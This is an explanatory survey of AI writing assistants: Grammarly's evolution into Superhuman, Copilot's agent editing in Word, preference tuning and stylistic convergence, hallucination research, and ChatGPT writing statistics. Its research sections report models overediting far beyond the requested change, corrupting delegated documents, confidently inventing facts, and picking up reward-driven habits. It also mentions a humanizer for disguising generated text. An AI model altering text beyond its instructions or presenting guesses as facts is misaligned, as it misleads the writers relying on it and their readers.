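# AI writing assistants: what they do, how good their text is, and what they change for the writer

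## What AI writing assistants do, from grammar correction to whole documents

An AI writing assistant is software that corrects, rewrites, continues or drafts text for a person who will send or publish it. Well-known examples include Grammarly, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini. Grammarly began as a grammar checker, Copilot works inside Word and Microsoft's other office programs, and Gemini works inside Gmail and Google Docs. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do much the same work when a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for improvements.

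Nearly all of these tools now run on large language models, which are programs trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. By repeating the prediction, a model can write at length, whereas older correction software could flag a comma but could not write a paragraph. The user steers the model with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, often with some text attached. A button marked "make it shorter" usually sends a prompt that the product's makers wrote in advance.

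Almost the only question to ask about a spelling checker is whether its corrections are right. When a program writes a whole paragraph, people also ask whether the paragraph is good and whether it still belongs to the writer. The last question covers several concerns. Homogenization means that texts by different people become more alike. Distortion is a systematic difference between what a writer's own text conveys and what the assisted text conveys. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it.

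### The tasks at each stage of writing

Most writing involves finding something to say, organizing it, drafting, revising and checking, though few people do these in strict order. AI assistants now offer help at every stage. Before drafting, a user can ask for ideas, objections or an outline. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for researchers, also lists titles, section structures and suggested citations. During drafting, an assistant can turn notes into paragraphs or continue an unfinished sentence. Afterwards, it can proofread a passage or make it shorter, friendlier or more formal. It can also comment on the text without changing it, by pointing out an unclear section or estimating how a certain reader will react, and it can find sources for and against a claim.

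The following made-up examples show four common requests.

| Task | What the writer supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar fix | "Each of the reports were late, and its causing problems." | "Each of the reports was late, and it's causing problems." |
| Tone rewrite | "You still haven't sent the figures. I need them today." (Make this friendlier.) | "Just checking in about the figures. Would you be able to send them today?" |
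| Draft from bullet points | Library closed March 3–7; new heating; returns box open; no fines | "The library will close from March 3 to 7 while we install new heating. You can still return books through the box outside, and we will not charge fines for that week." |
| Scene of fiction | A brother and sister clear out their dead father's workshop. They argue and never mention him. | "Take the lathe," said Ruth. "I don't want the lathe." She went on wrapping the chisels in newspaper, smallest first. "Then why drive four hours?" |

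The grammar fix has more or less one right answer, but the other requests leave gaps that the program has to fill. It makes the email friendlier by turning an order into a question. It puts the returns box outside the building, a detail that isn't in the librarian's notes. In the workshop scene, it supplies nearly everything on the page, from the chisels to the four-hour drive. A writer may be glad of all this but has made a smaller share of the decisions.

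Two people can also use an assistant at the same stage of writing and get quite different things from it. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of students' academic writing, separates shallow uses from deep ones by how far the student engages with the material. Asking for an outline to start a draft counts as shallow, while asking for help ordering points the student already has counts as deep. Similarly, a grammar and spelling check is shallow, while asking which sections are unclear is deep. A shallow use may still produce a good text.

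*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), which takes its ideas from university writing centers, finds that many AI writing assistants treat the model as a co-author, while others give feedback for the writer to act on. The paper notes that directive feedback, such as telling the writer to change a word, can also reduce the writer's sense of being in charge. *Reactive Writers* (2026) divides assistance more finely into structured guidance, critical feedback, exploration and active co-writing, and it counts autocomplete as active co-writing. Autocomplete may add only half a sentence, but its suggestion can arrive before the writer has an idea, whereas classical theories of writing, as the paper describes them, start with the writer's idea.

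AI writing assistants help more with some stages of writing than with others. *LogicTree* (2026) reports interviews with six academic writers, five of whom began with fragments and rough outlines and gradually worked them into sequence. Four rarely relied on AI to organize the logic of a whole text. One needed a structure to rearrange and complained of getting finished prose instead, "a block of text that I then have to break down". Five said the tools helped mainly with local expression, such as rewording, and three had seen revisions that read smoothly but whose reasoning was unsound. The sample is very small, and novelists or office workers might answer differently.

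### Grammarly, from rules to agents

Max Lytvyn, Alex Shevchenko and Dmytro Lider founded Grammarly in 2009. Grammarly's *The AI writing partner for work* describes the first product as a grammar checker for students. In Tech Brew's *Grammarly's plans for the generative AI boom* (2023), Rahul Roy-Chowdhury, then global head of product, said it started as a rule-based system. People write the rules for such a system by hand as if-then instructions, such as "if the subject is singular and the verb is plural, underline the verb." In 2017 the company added deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. The linguists who had helped write the rules now also labeled the examples.

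Grammarly's *How We Use AI to Enhance Your Writing* (2019) uses commas as an example to explain how its system learns. Developers show the system sentences with misplaced commas so it can learn to recognize mistakes, and sentences with correctly placed ones so it can learn to fix them. If many users ignore a suggestion, staff adjust the algorithm behind it. The system did less well on errors planted on purpose, because these often differ from the ones people make naturally.

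All of this was still correction, and Roy-Chowdhury told Tech Brew in February 2023 that the product was "very concentrated in the revision phase". A month later Grammarly announced GrammarlyGO, which could compose a draft from a prompt, answer an email, rewrite a passage for tone or length, and propose ideas and outlines. The text came from OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly enlists the power of generative AI to write and edit text* (2023). To answer an email, the writer could click a single button, such as "I'm interested" or "I'm not interested", and GrammarlyGO would draft a matching reply.

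In August 2025 Grammarly divided the work among specialized "agents". In research and most of the industry, a writing agent plans and carries out several steps in a document by itself. Grammarly uses the word more loosely, for a tool with one job. The agents Grammarly (2025) described include a proofreader, a paraphraser and a plagiarism checker. Reader Reactions predicts what a professor, manager or client will take away from a text and what may confuse them. AI Grader estimates a grade using a marking scheme that the student uploads. Citation Finder looks for evidence that supports or disputes a claim, and formats the reference.

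One of the agents was an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Grammarly's current home page, *Free AI Writing Assistance*, lists the detector next to a "humanizer", which supposedly gives writing more personality. A customer can therefore generate a paragraph, test whether it looks generated, and have the program rewrite it to look less so. In June 2026 the company also bought a well-known detection service, according to Washenko's *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero* (2026). It has also had a dispute over its Expert Review feature, which, according to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, passes off advice as that of living people who had not agreed to it.

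On October 29, 2025, Grammarly Inc. renamed itself Superhuman, after an email program it had acquired (SiliconANGLE, *Grammarly transforms into AI-enabled productivity suite with Superhuman rebrand*, 2025). Grammarly continues as one product in a suite with the email program, the document workspace Coda and a new assistant, Superhuman Go. Grammarly (2025) described Go as an assistant that follows the user across browser tabs and applications, coordinates other agents and drafts in the user's voice.

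The newest version, Superhuman's personal AI assistant, dates from November 19, 2026. According to Dotson (2026), in *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite*, users can name the assistant, give it work and have it watch projects and to-do lists in the background. It learns from the user's past replies and, the company says, comes to write like the user. Only a test could show whether the people who receive such drafts, or the users themselves, would recognize the voice.

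In the company blog post *Go 1.0*, Silverstein openly describes how small corrections are meant to lead users to trust the program with larger jobs. The post imagines a salesperson who writes up notes after each customer call. At first, Go corrects the notes against the transcript. Later, the salesperson lets it "take the first stab" and edits the result, and eventually tells it to write the call log from then on. Grammarly has followed roughly the same path since 2009.

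### Copilot in Word, from side panel to direct editing

When Microsoft introduced Copilot in March 2023, it said the tool would write first drafts in Word for users to edit (Microsoft, 2023). Copilot could draw on the user's documents, emails and calendar, and could shorten, rewrite or comment on text when asked. Microsoft wrote that Copilot would sometimes be right and sometimes "usefully wrong", and that the user stayed in control as the author.

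The early version of Copilot sat in a panel beside the document. People asked it questions or had it generate a draft, then pasted the draft in and edited it themselves, according to *Microsoft Copilot Just Changed How You Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, a blog post by the IT firm Aldridge. In *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), Microsoft calls this version a "passive partner" and explains that the models of the time were not good enough to operate the applications.

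Agent Mode in Microsoft's Copilot, which began rolling out to some subscribers in September 2025, can edit a document directly. Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025) promotes it as "vibe writing", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain words and a model writes the code. One of its sample prompts asks Copilot to update a monthly report. Copilot has to take the new figures from an email, replace the table in the document, compare the results with the previous month's report and summarize the highlights. It may ask the user a question as it works. An assistant in a side panel could have written the summary, but the user would have had to do the other steps.

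Microsoft next planned to have the ordinary chat in Word edit the open document directly, according to its February 2026 planning notice, *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word*. Users would be able to review and undo every change, and to switch the feature off. This became the default for paying Copilot customers on April 22, 2026.

That same month, Microsoft gave Copilot control of Word's revision marks and comments, with lawyers and accountants in mind, because they need to see exactly what has changed in a document. *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) suggests instructions to try. One tells Copilot to turn on tracked changes and tighten the executive summary, rewriting whole sentences only when necessary. Another tells it to add comments wherever the finance or legal department needs to confirm something. A third asks for a summary, at the top of the document, of all unresolved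 changes and comments. This summary is useful in a long contract, but a hurried reader may rely on it instead of checking the edits themselves.

Microsoft offers a Word agent that is separate from Agent Mode. Agent Mode edits a file the user is working on, while the Word agent produces a new file from a single prompt in Copilot's chat window (Patton, *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft's *Word Agent* (2025) says the agent is meant for long, information-dense work such as strategic plans, policy documents and technical papers. The agent handles research, structure and formatting. Microsoft released a preview in November 2025 and scheduled the general release for February 2026.

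Microsoft says the change has made Copilot more useful, and cites about a month of figures for Word: tries per user per week rose by 52 percent, retention of new users by 11 percent and the rate of thumbs-up ratings by 21 percent. The company gives no starting levels and no comparison group. The rise in tries is especially hard to interpret, since people try again both when they like a tool and when the first result was bad. In the subtitle of *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, Maruccia asks what "engagement" in a word processor even means. The thumbs-up rate is a more direct measure of usefulness, but it covers only people who click, and a user can like a document that contains mistakes.

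Google's Help Me Write tool drafts an email from one prompt, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it learns a user's greetings and sign-offs from old emails. By Google's internal count, 70 percent of the business customers who used the tool accepted its suggestion, but this figure does not measure how much they changed the text before sending it. In September 2026, Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) announced that users could request these tasks from Gmail, Drive or the company's chat program. Previously, they had to prompt inside each application.

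### Chatbots and tools for fiction

Many people use a general chatbot instead of dedicated writing software. It will proofread, rephrase or draft whatever they paste in, and for some purposes it may work better than a word processor's built-in checker. In *Copilot and Gemini crushed Microsoft Editor in my month‑long proofreading test*, Endicott (2026) ran articles for Windows Central through two chatbots and through Microsoft Editor, the conventional checker in Word. The chatbots caught mistakes that Editor missed, and Endicott switched. This is one journalist's experience with one kind of text, but it shows that correction, the oldest task in the field, no longer requires a specialized product.

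The drawback of a separate chatbot is that the writer has to move text between it and the document. Silverstein, who sells a rival product, lists the steps: stop work, switch applications, explain the context, wait, copy and paste. Some chatbots can now open a user's files, but anyone who has edited a long document this way will recognize these steps.

Context is a bigger problem in fiction, because a novel contains hundreds of facts that have to stay consistent. Sudowrite, a commercial program for fiction writers, stores notes on characters, setting and plot and supplies them to the model when it generates text. It can continue a scene from the cursor, rewrite a passage or suggest sensory details for highlighted text. A chatbot can also do these things if the author keeps supplying information about the characters.

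Programs that invent stories are much older than language models. *Making the Write Connections* (2025), which matches writing tools to writers' needs, cites TALE-SPIN, a 1970s program that made simple tales by giving characters goals and working out what they would do. Recent research tools are mostly designed to give writers control. *PromptCanvas* (2025) provides a workspace where writers build prompts from small adjustable widgets, so they can try a variation without writing a new prompt from scratch. This emphasis on control makes sense for creative work, because many novelists write for the sake of the sentences, while someone announcing that the library is closing may be happy not to think about them.

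### How the interface divides the work

The work left to the writer depends a good deal on the assistant's interface. An inline suggestion continues the text at the cursor, and the writer accepts, edits or ignores it. Grammarly's underlines work similarly on words the writer has already typed. With both, the writer composes the text and makes many small decisions about it, each on a few words and often in a second or less. The writer doesn't need to explain anything to the program, since the text so far serves as the instruction.

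In a chat, the writer first has to describe what they want. The program writes a passage, and the writer judges it, asks for another version, and moves what is worth keeping into the document. This takes more effort per request, but it also creates a pause, because nothing enters the document until the writer puts it there.

An agent removes that pause. The user states a goal, the program works out the steps and changes the document, and the user mostly judges the changes at the end, all at once. Reviewing a policy paper they did not write is probably easier to do badly than deciding whether to accept three words at the cursor. Microsoft's tracked changes are one way to address this, as are the progress messages that show what Copilot is working on during a long edit.

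Accounts differ on whether AI assistants are taking over more of the writer's work or less. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a shift from "AI writes for you" to "AI writes with you", in which the program handles polish, citation formats and first drafts while researchers keep responsibility for argument and scientific judgment. Commercial products seem to be moving in the opposite direction. Microsoft's Word agent takes over research and structure, which are hard to separate from argument, and Go's makers look forward to users no longer writing the call log. Both accounts may be right about their own users, since scientists are accountable for their papers in a way that few people are for a call log.

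A single product can also combine all of these interfaces. Superhuman says Go appears as underlines in the text, a chat at the side of the screen, a menu that opens when the user highlights something, a participant in the workplace messaging program Slack, and a separate application. According to Superhuman's *What's new*, the company's document editor gained the option to rewrite highlighted text at the cursor on September 29, 2026. The company's main selling point for Go is that it offers help unasked, while a chatbot waits for a request.

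That makes it important when the user gives approval, and the company's own descriptions of this do not quite agree. Superhuman promises that nothing happens without the user's approval, but Silverstein invites users to have Go monitor a Slack channel and "respond to requests automatically". Perhaps setting up the automation counts as approval. If so, the user has agreed in advance to a type of message and may never read the particular one Go sends.

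## How the assistants produce text and why their prose converges

Suppose a writer highlights a paragraph and clicks a button marked "make it friendlier". The assistant's software puts together a prompt for the language model. The prompt usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that the user doesn't see. The instruction behind the button follows, then the highlighted paragraph and perhaps some of the text around it. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model.

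The model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Thank you for your", it might give "email" a probability of 0.4, "patience" 0.2 and "trombone" almost nothing. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

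Two settings control the random draw of each token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and a lower temperature favors the most likely tokens more strongly. Top-p sampling cuts off unlikely tokens. At 0.9, it keeps only the most likely ones that together make up 90 percent of the probability. Because the draw is random, clicking the same button twice can give two different paragraphs.

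Finally, the software compares the new paragraph with the old one and marks the differences, crossing out deletions and underlining insertions. Often the model has written a whole new paragraph, even though the marks make it look as if an editor had corrected the old one.

### Why a light edit can change a whole passage

To fix one comma by regenerating a passage, the model has to reproduce every other word. Models copy very well because the original is in the prompt, but each copied word is still a prediction. If a model copied each word correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and the slips were independent, a 500-word passage would have no stray changes only about 61 percent of the time. Real slips are less random and lean toward more probable wording, so an ordinary phrase replaces an odd one and the writer may not notice.

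Researchers on grammar correction distinguish minimal edits, which only fix errors, from fluency edits, which make a text sound more natural. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), models given a plain instruction such as "Correct the grammatical errors" systematically overcorrect, swapping synonyms and rephrasing clauses that were already correct. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that standard tests of minimal correction penalize a wrong change more heavily than a missed error, so overcorrecting lowers a model's score.

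The same thing happens with computer code, where it is easier to measure. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest repair for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often fixed the bug but also rewrote a lot of other code. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce this, but training that rewarded small edits did. Overediting therefore seems to depend partly on what developers reward.

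Another approach is to have the model write only the changes. *Reviser* (2026) describes a small experimental model that does this. On a general test of editing, it beat three instruction-following models, which rewrote almost every input. However, a conventional rewriting model was better at grammar, and *Reviser* wrote less partly because it barely carried out most paraphrasing requests.

Models can do more damage when they edit whole documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. One pair told the model to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then to merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Over ten such round trips, the three strongest models lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content.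 The team also tested four models with tools that let them make targeted changes without regenerating the file. These models did slightly worse with the tools, and still mostly wrote out whole files.

These reorganizations were much more demanding than fixing commas. Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a deliberate stress test and reports that degradation in Python code averages less than 1 percent. A policy paper has no compiler to reject a missing clause, but comparing the edited version with the original will at least show every change, however the model produced it.

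### How preference tuning narrows style

A base model, which has had only its first training, can continue almost any text but is awkward to use as an assistant. Developers next train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give answers preferred by human raters or by a model that imitates their judgments. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference tuning makes the output less varied because raters favor familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process.

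The argument fits in a few lines of algebra. Let y be a possible answer to a prompt and p(y) its probability under the original model, which serves as a measure of how familiar the text is. Suppose the raters' reward is

reward(y) = quality(y) + α·log p(y)

where α is the weight they give to familiarity. If α is zero, only quality counts.

Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward, but it subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(y)/p(y)), so a larger β means a stronger pull back. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That requires reward(y) − β·log(π(y)/p(y)) to be equal for all answers, and rearranging gives

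π(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(reward(y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Putting in the reward from above turns the familiarity term into an extra power of p(y):

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1+α/β)·exp(quality(y)/β)

Whenever α is above zero, the exponent on p(y) is above 1, and likely answers gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

Suppose the original model gives three equally good openings for a story probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two writers who send the same prompt get the same opening rises from 38 to 64 percent. The rarest opening is no worse than it was, but to keep its old odds against the most common one, it would have to be better by about 1.8β.

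*Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings to test whether raters do this. Both answers in a pair had the same score for correctness, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Some of this α may reflect good judgment, because the clearer of two equally correct answers can be both more probable and better.

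The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For texts of n tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βn). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and 100 tokens, it is about 1.06, far below 3. Even so, if one version of a text is a million times as probable as another, this exponent slightly more than doubles that advantage. The size of the effect is less well established than its direction.

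*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared word use in two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before preference tuning and one from after. When the versions continued thousands of scientific abstracts, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version to 51 in the later one. The later version had also gone through other training, which could have contributed to the change, so Juzek and Ward also tested people's preferences directly. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of the later version's favored words they contained. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

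That preference is so small that a single rater would probably never notice having it. Training can enlarge it because the formula divides rewards by β. If two versions start out equally likely, a 52.4 percent preference becomes odds of about 2.6 to 1 when β is 0.1 and nearly 7 to 1 when β is 0.05.

### Other causes of the narrowing

The last calculation would work just as well if the raters were responding to quality instead of familiarity, because with a small β, any difference in reward concentrates the output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to maximizing average reward, which pushes the model toward a few winning outcomes, while the pull back to the original model only resists that push. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a pull, every option the original model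 allowed keeps some probability. However, a writer is unlikely to request enough suggestions to see an option with a probability of one in ten thousand.

The narrowing can also begin before preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, by generating 16 answers to each prompt. In the Think version, which reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the variety in meaning, and preference tuning removed another 4. In the Instruct version, the same stages removed 38 percent and then 23. Think was trained on answers from just two other models, while Instruct was trained on a wider mix. This suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal, though the comparison isn't clean because Instruct started from a partly trained Think. Other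 work found the loss mainly in preference tuning, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

In fiction, Olmo's base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per 16 attempts, while the finished versions produced about 2.6. A model used as a judge still chose the finished versions' stories more than 97 percent of the time. Think's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories grew more alike, so a writer who asks for another version may get much the same idea in different words.

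A lighthouse keeper named Elias keeps turning up in AI-written stories. Familiarity cannot easily explain this, because *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) finds that the name is uncommon in literature, on the web and even among the stories used in later training. Of 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's later training, about 3,053 (3.8 percent) contained one or more of 11 unusual words typical of these tales, but those stories had an outsized influence on what the model wrote. One possible reason, which the paper leaves for future work, is that training favored the most harmless stories.

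Collapse is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the output of some models, on some data, varies more than the human texts it is supposed to match. It agrees with Zhang and colleagues, however, that even a perfect model of the raters would preserve their preference for conventional text.

### Similar answers from different models

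Different models also give similar answers, so switching models may do little to help a writer avoid these habits. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot use, 50 times at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones score 1. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

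Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes, but do not settle the question. Under the formula, tuning could increase a modest resemblance between two models even if neither company copied the other. Suppose a second model gives the three story openings probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. Before tuning, the two models choose the same opening 37 percent of the time. After both are tuned with an exponent of 3, they do so 56 percent of the time.

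Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are far too low a baseline for judging similarity. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone even when their ideas differ. When the team compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

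In the re-analysis, the metaphor of time as a river still appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither team had a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Rewording the request helps somewhat. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for five answers with their probabilities, and reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing. For jokes, though, asking for five without probabilities raised the variety score from 30 to 59, and including probabilities raised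 it only to 63. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities had little or no advantage over asking for many answers at once. A novelist can therefore ask for a list without probabilities, though someone still has to choose from it.

The theory predicts that sameness should be greatest where many answers would do equally well, as with slogans and story openings, and least where the facts fix the answer. Sameness should also shrink when the writer puts more into the prompt, because p(y) depends on the prompt, and two detailed drafts on different subjects don't lead to the same continuation. But the algebra can't show how much of the model's version people keep, or whether their finished texts grow more alike, so experiments with human writers have to measure both.

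### Why fluent text can be false and long text inconsistent

The training that makes a model's prose smooth can also make it wrong. It rewards the model for predicting what people write, and a plausible falsehood can be as easy to predict as a fact. The library notice in the earlier examples had to include the location of the returns box, and the model wrote "outside", a likely guess, with nothing in the wording to show it was one.

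Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that good prediction itself leads a language model to invent some facts. Many facts, such as the opening dates of small village libraries, appear once in the training text or never, and the missing ones can't be worked out from a pattern. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things are true, has to give some probability to plausible dates it has never seen, so some of those dates appear in the text it generates. They found no such statistical reason for inventing references to books and articles that the training text mentions repeatedly.

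Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth making. Raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a convincing fabrication can earn more reward than admitting ignorance.

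An assistant can get facts wrong even when the writer supplies them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how frequent associations in the training text can override evidence in the prompt. For example, if a writer's notes mention a conference in Paris, Texas, the draft may include details about Paris, France. Accuracy checks are needed to determine how often assistants make such mistakes.

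Consistency is a further difficulty in long texts, because the model produces each token from the text so far. Unless the software supplies a plan or notes, the model has no separate record that the narrator's sister is left-handed or that three recommendations were promised in chapter two, and it has to recover such details from many pages of other material. If it gets one wrong, the error becomes part of the text from which it produces the rest. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes another failure, in which a long output gradually loses variety or starts to loop.

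Repeated editing has a similar effect. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 for fidelity after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. Longer documents and irrelevant files in the prompt reduced fidelity further. Someone who tries an assistant on two pages may therefore overestimate how well it will handle a book.

### Where values enter

A writing assistant's opinions, or at least the slant of its prose, can come from several sources, starting with the training text. The most common patterns in that text often reflect social biases, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out, and concentrating on those patterns strengthens the biases. The examples used for supervised fine-tuning matter too. On a test with contested questions of value, Think lost 78 percent of its variety in meaning by the end of training, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute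 to its having had only two teachers.

The raters hired to compare answers may have different ideas about good English or good manners from the people who later use the product. Raters also differ among themselves. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per item and found frequent disagreement about which of two answers was better. The reward models they tested, which stand in for raters during training, matched average human opinion less well on the items where raters disagreed. A single score for each answer cannot show that raters were split over it.

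Each company's choices also shape its assistant's prose. Rates of em dashes differ between providers, which *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces to later training, and Llama models produced none. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of its responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, the personality's hidden instructions told the model to explore the world's strangeness without being too serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward for the Nerdy style, which scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked.

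The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a feedback loop in training spread the goblin habit to responses for users who had never chosen the personality, and that OpenAI eventually withdrew both the personality and the reward. Readers can easily notice mentions of goblins. But a reward that slightly favored cheerful accounts of a company's bad quarter could spread that tone in the same way, and detecting it would probably require comparing many assisted and unassisted drafts.

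## Records of what people ask for and what they publish

How far a model's habits spread depends on how often people ask it to write and how much of the result they publish. Chatbot companies keep logs of the requests, but these don't record what people do with the answers. Researchers can also look for traces of AI in published text, which shows what reached readers but not how the writer used the assistant.

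### Writing requests to ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages from consumer accounts by topic and found that writing made up 28.1 percent of all messages, almost the same share as practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice. The study covered 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read the messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted them by following written instructions. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, explains on the blog forklightning that the model labeled one message at a time and could use the ten messages before it as context.

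Much of this writing help started from text the user already had. Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6 percent of all messages and translation another 4.5 percent, together a little over half of the writing category. United Nations University puts the share that modifies the user's text at two-thirds. This higher figure seems to include the category "argument or summary generation". *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) puts personal writing at 8 percent of use and fiction at 1.4 percent, which leaves about 3.6 percent for arguments and summaries. Adding those to editing and translation gives two-thirds. A summary starts from an existing text, but an argument may not, so "between half and two-thirds" is a safer reading.

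Counting messages can also hide who wrote a text. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a cover letter, then asks it to make it shorter, then warmer, then shorter again. Only one of the four messages asks for new text, although ChatGPT wrote the whole letter. The sorting instructions reserve the editing label for text the user supplies, but a user can paste in a letter that another chatbot wrote. Deming calls classifying messages "an art rather than a science", partly because the full context of a request is rarely visible.

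The same problem affects a much smaller study of college students' chat logs. According to PsyPost, students asked ChatGPT to write original text in 18.6 percent of 290 prompts, and most often wanted help with revision, such as shortening sentences. But a single request for original text could have produced an entire essay, while a revision request might have changed ten words.

Newer data show that writing's share of ChatGPT requests has fallen. OpenAI now publishes monthly figures, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the files released on October 26, 2026.

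| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

OpenAI samples a million messages a month from adults and sorts them with the instructions from the 2025 study, but the two series don't match exactly. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the earlier study put non-work requests at 53 percent in June 2024, while the new series starts at 48.4 percent a month later. OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures to protect privacy. However, a fall of almost 13 points in writing is too large to be sampling error.

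People are asking ChatGPT for more help with writing, but their other requests have grown faster. Deming reports that in the year from June 2024, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold. The two kinds started out roughly equal, so the total grew nearly sixfold. Over about the same period, writing fell from 34 to 24 percent of messages, so the number of writing requests must have roughly quadrupled.

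Some of the shift may come from new users with different needs. The share of requests from adults under 25, many of whom have essays to write, fell from 39.3 percent to 30.6 percent between July 2024 and September 2026. But Deming found that more than two-thirds of the earlier growth in non-work use came from existing users whose habits changed.

### Writing at work, and writing with Claude

In the 2025 study, writing accounted for about 40 percent of work messages. Work messages were 27 percent of the total, so work writing made up about 11 percent of all messages. The classifier labeled most of the writing on consumer accounts as unrelated to work, but it had no information about users' occupations, so it might have misclassified a teacher's letter to a parent as private.

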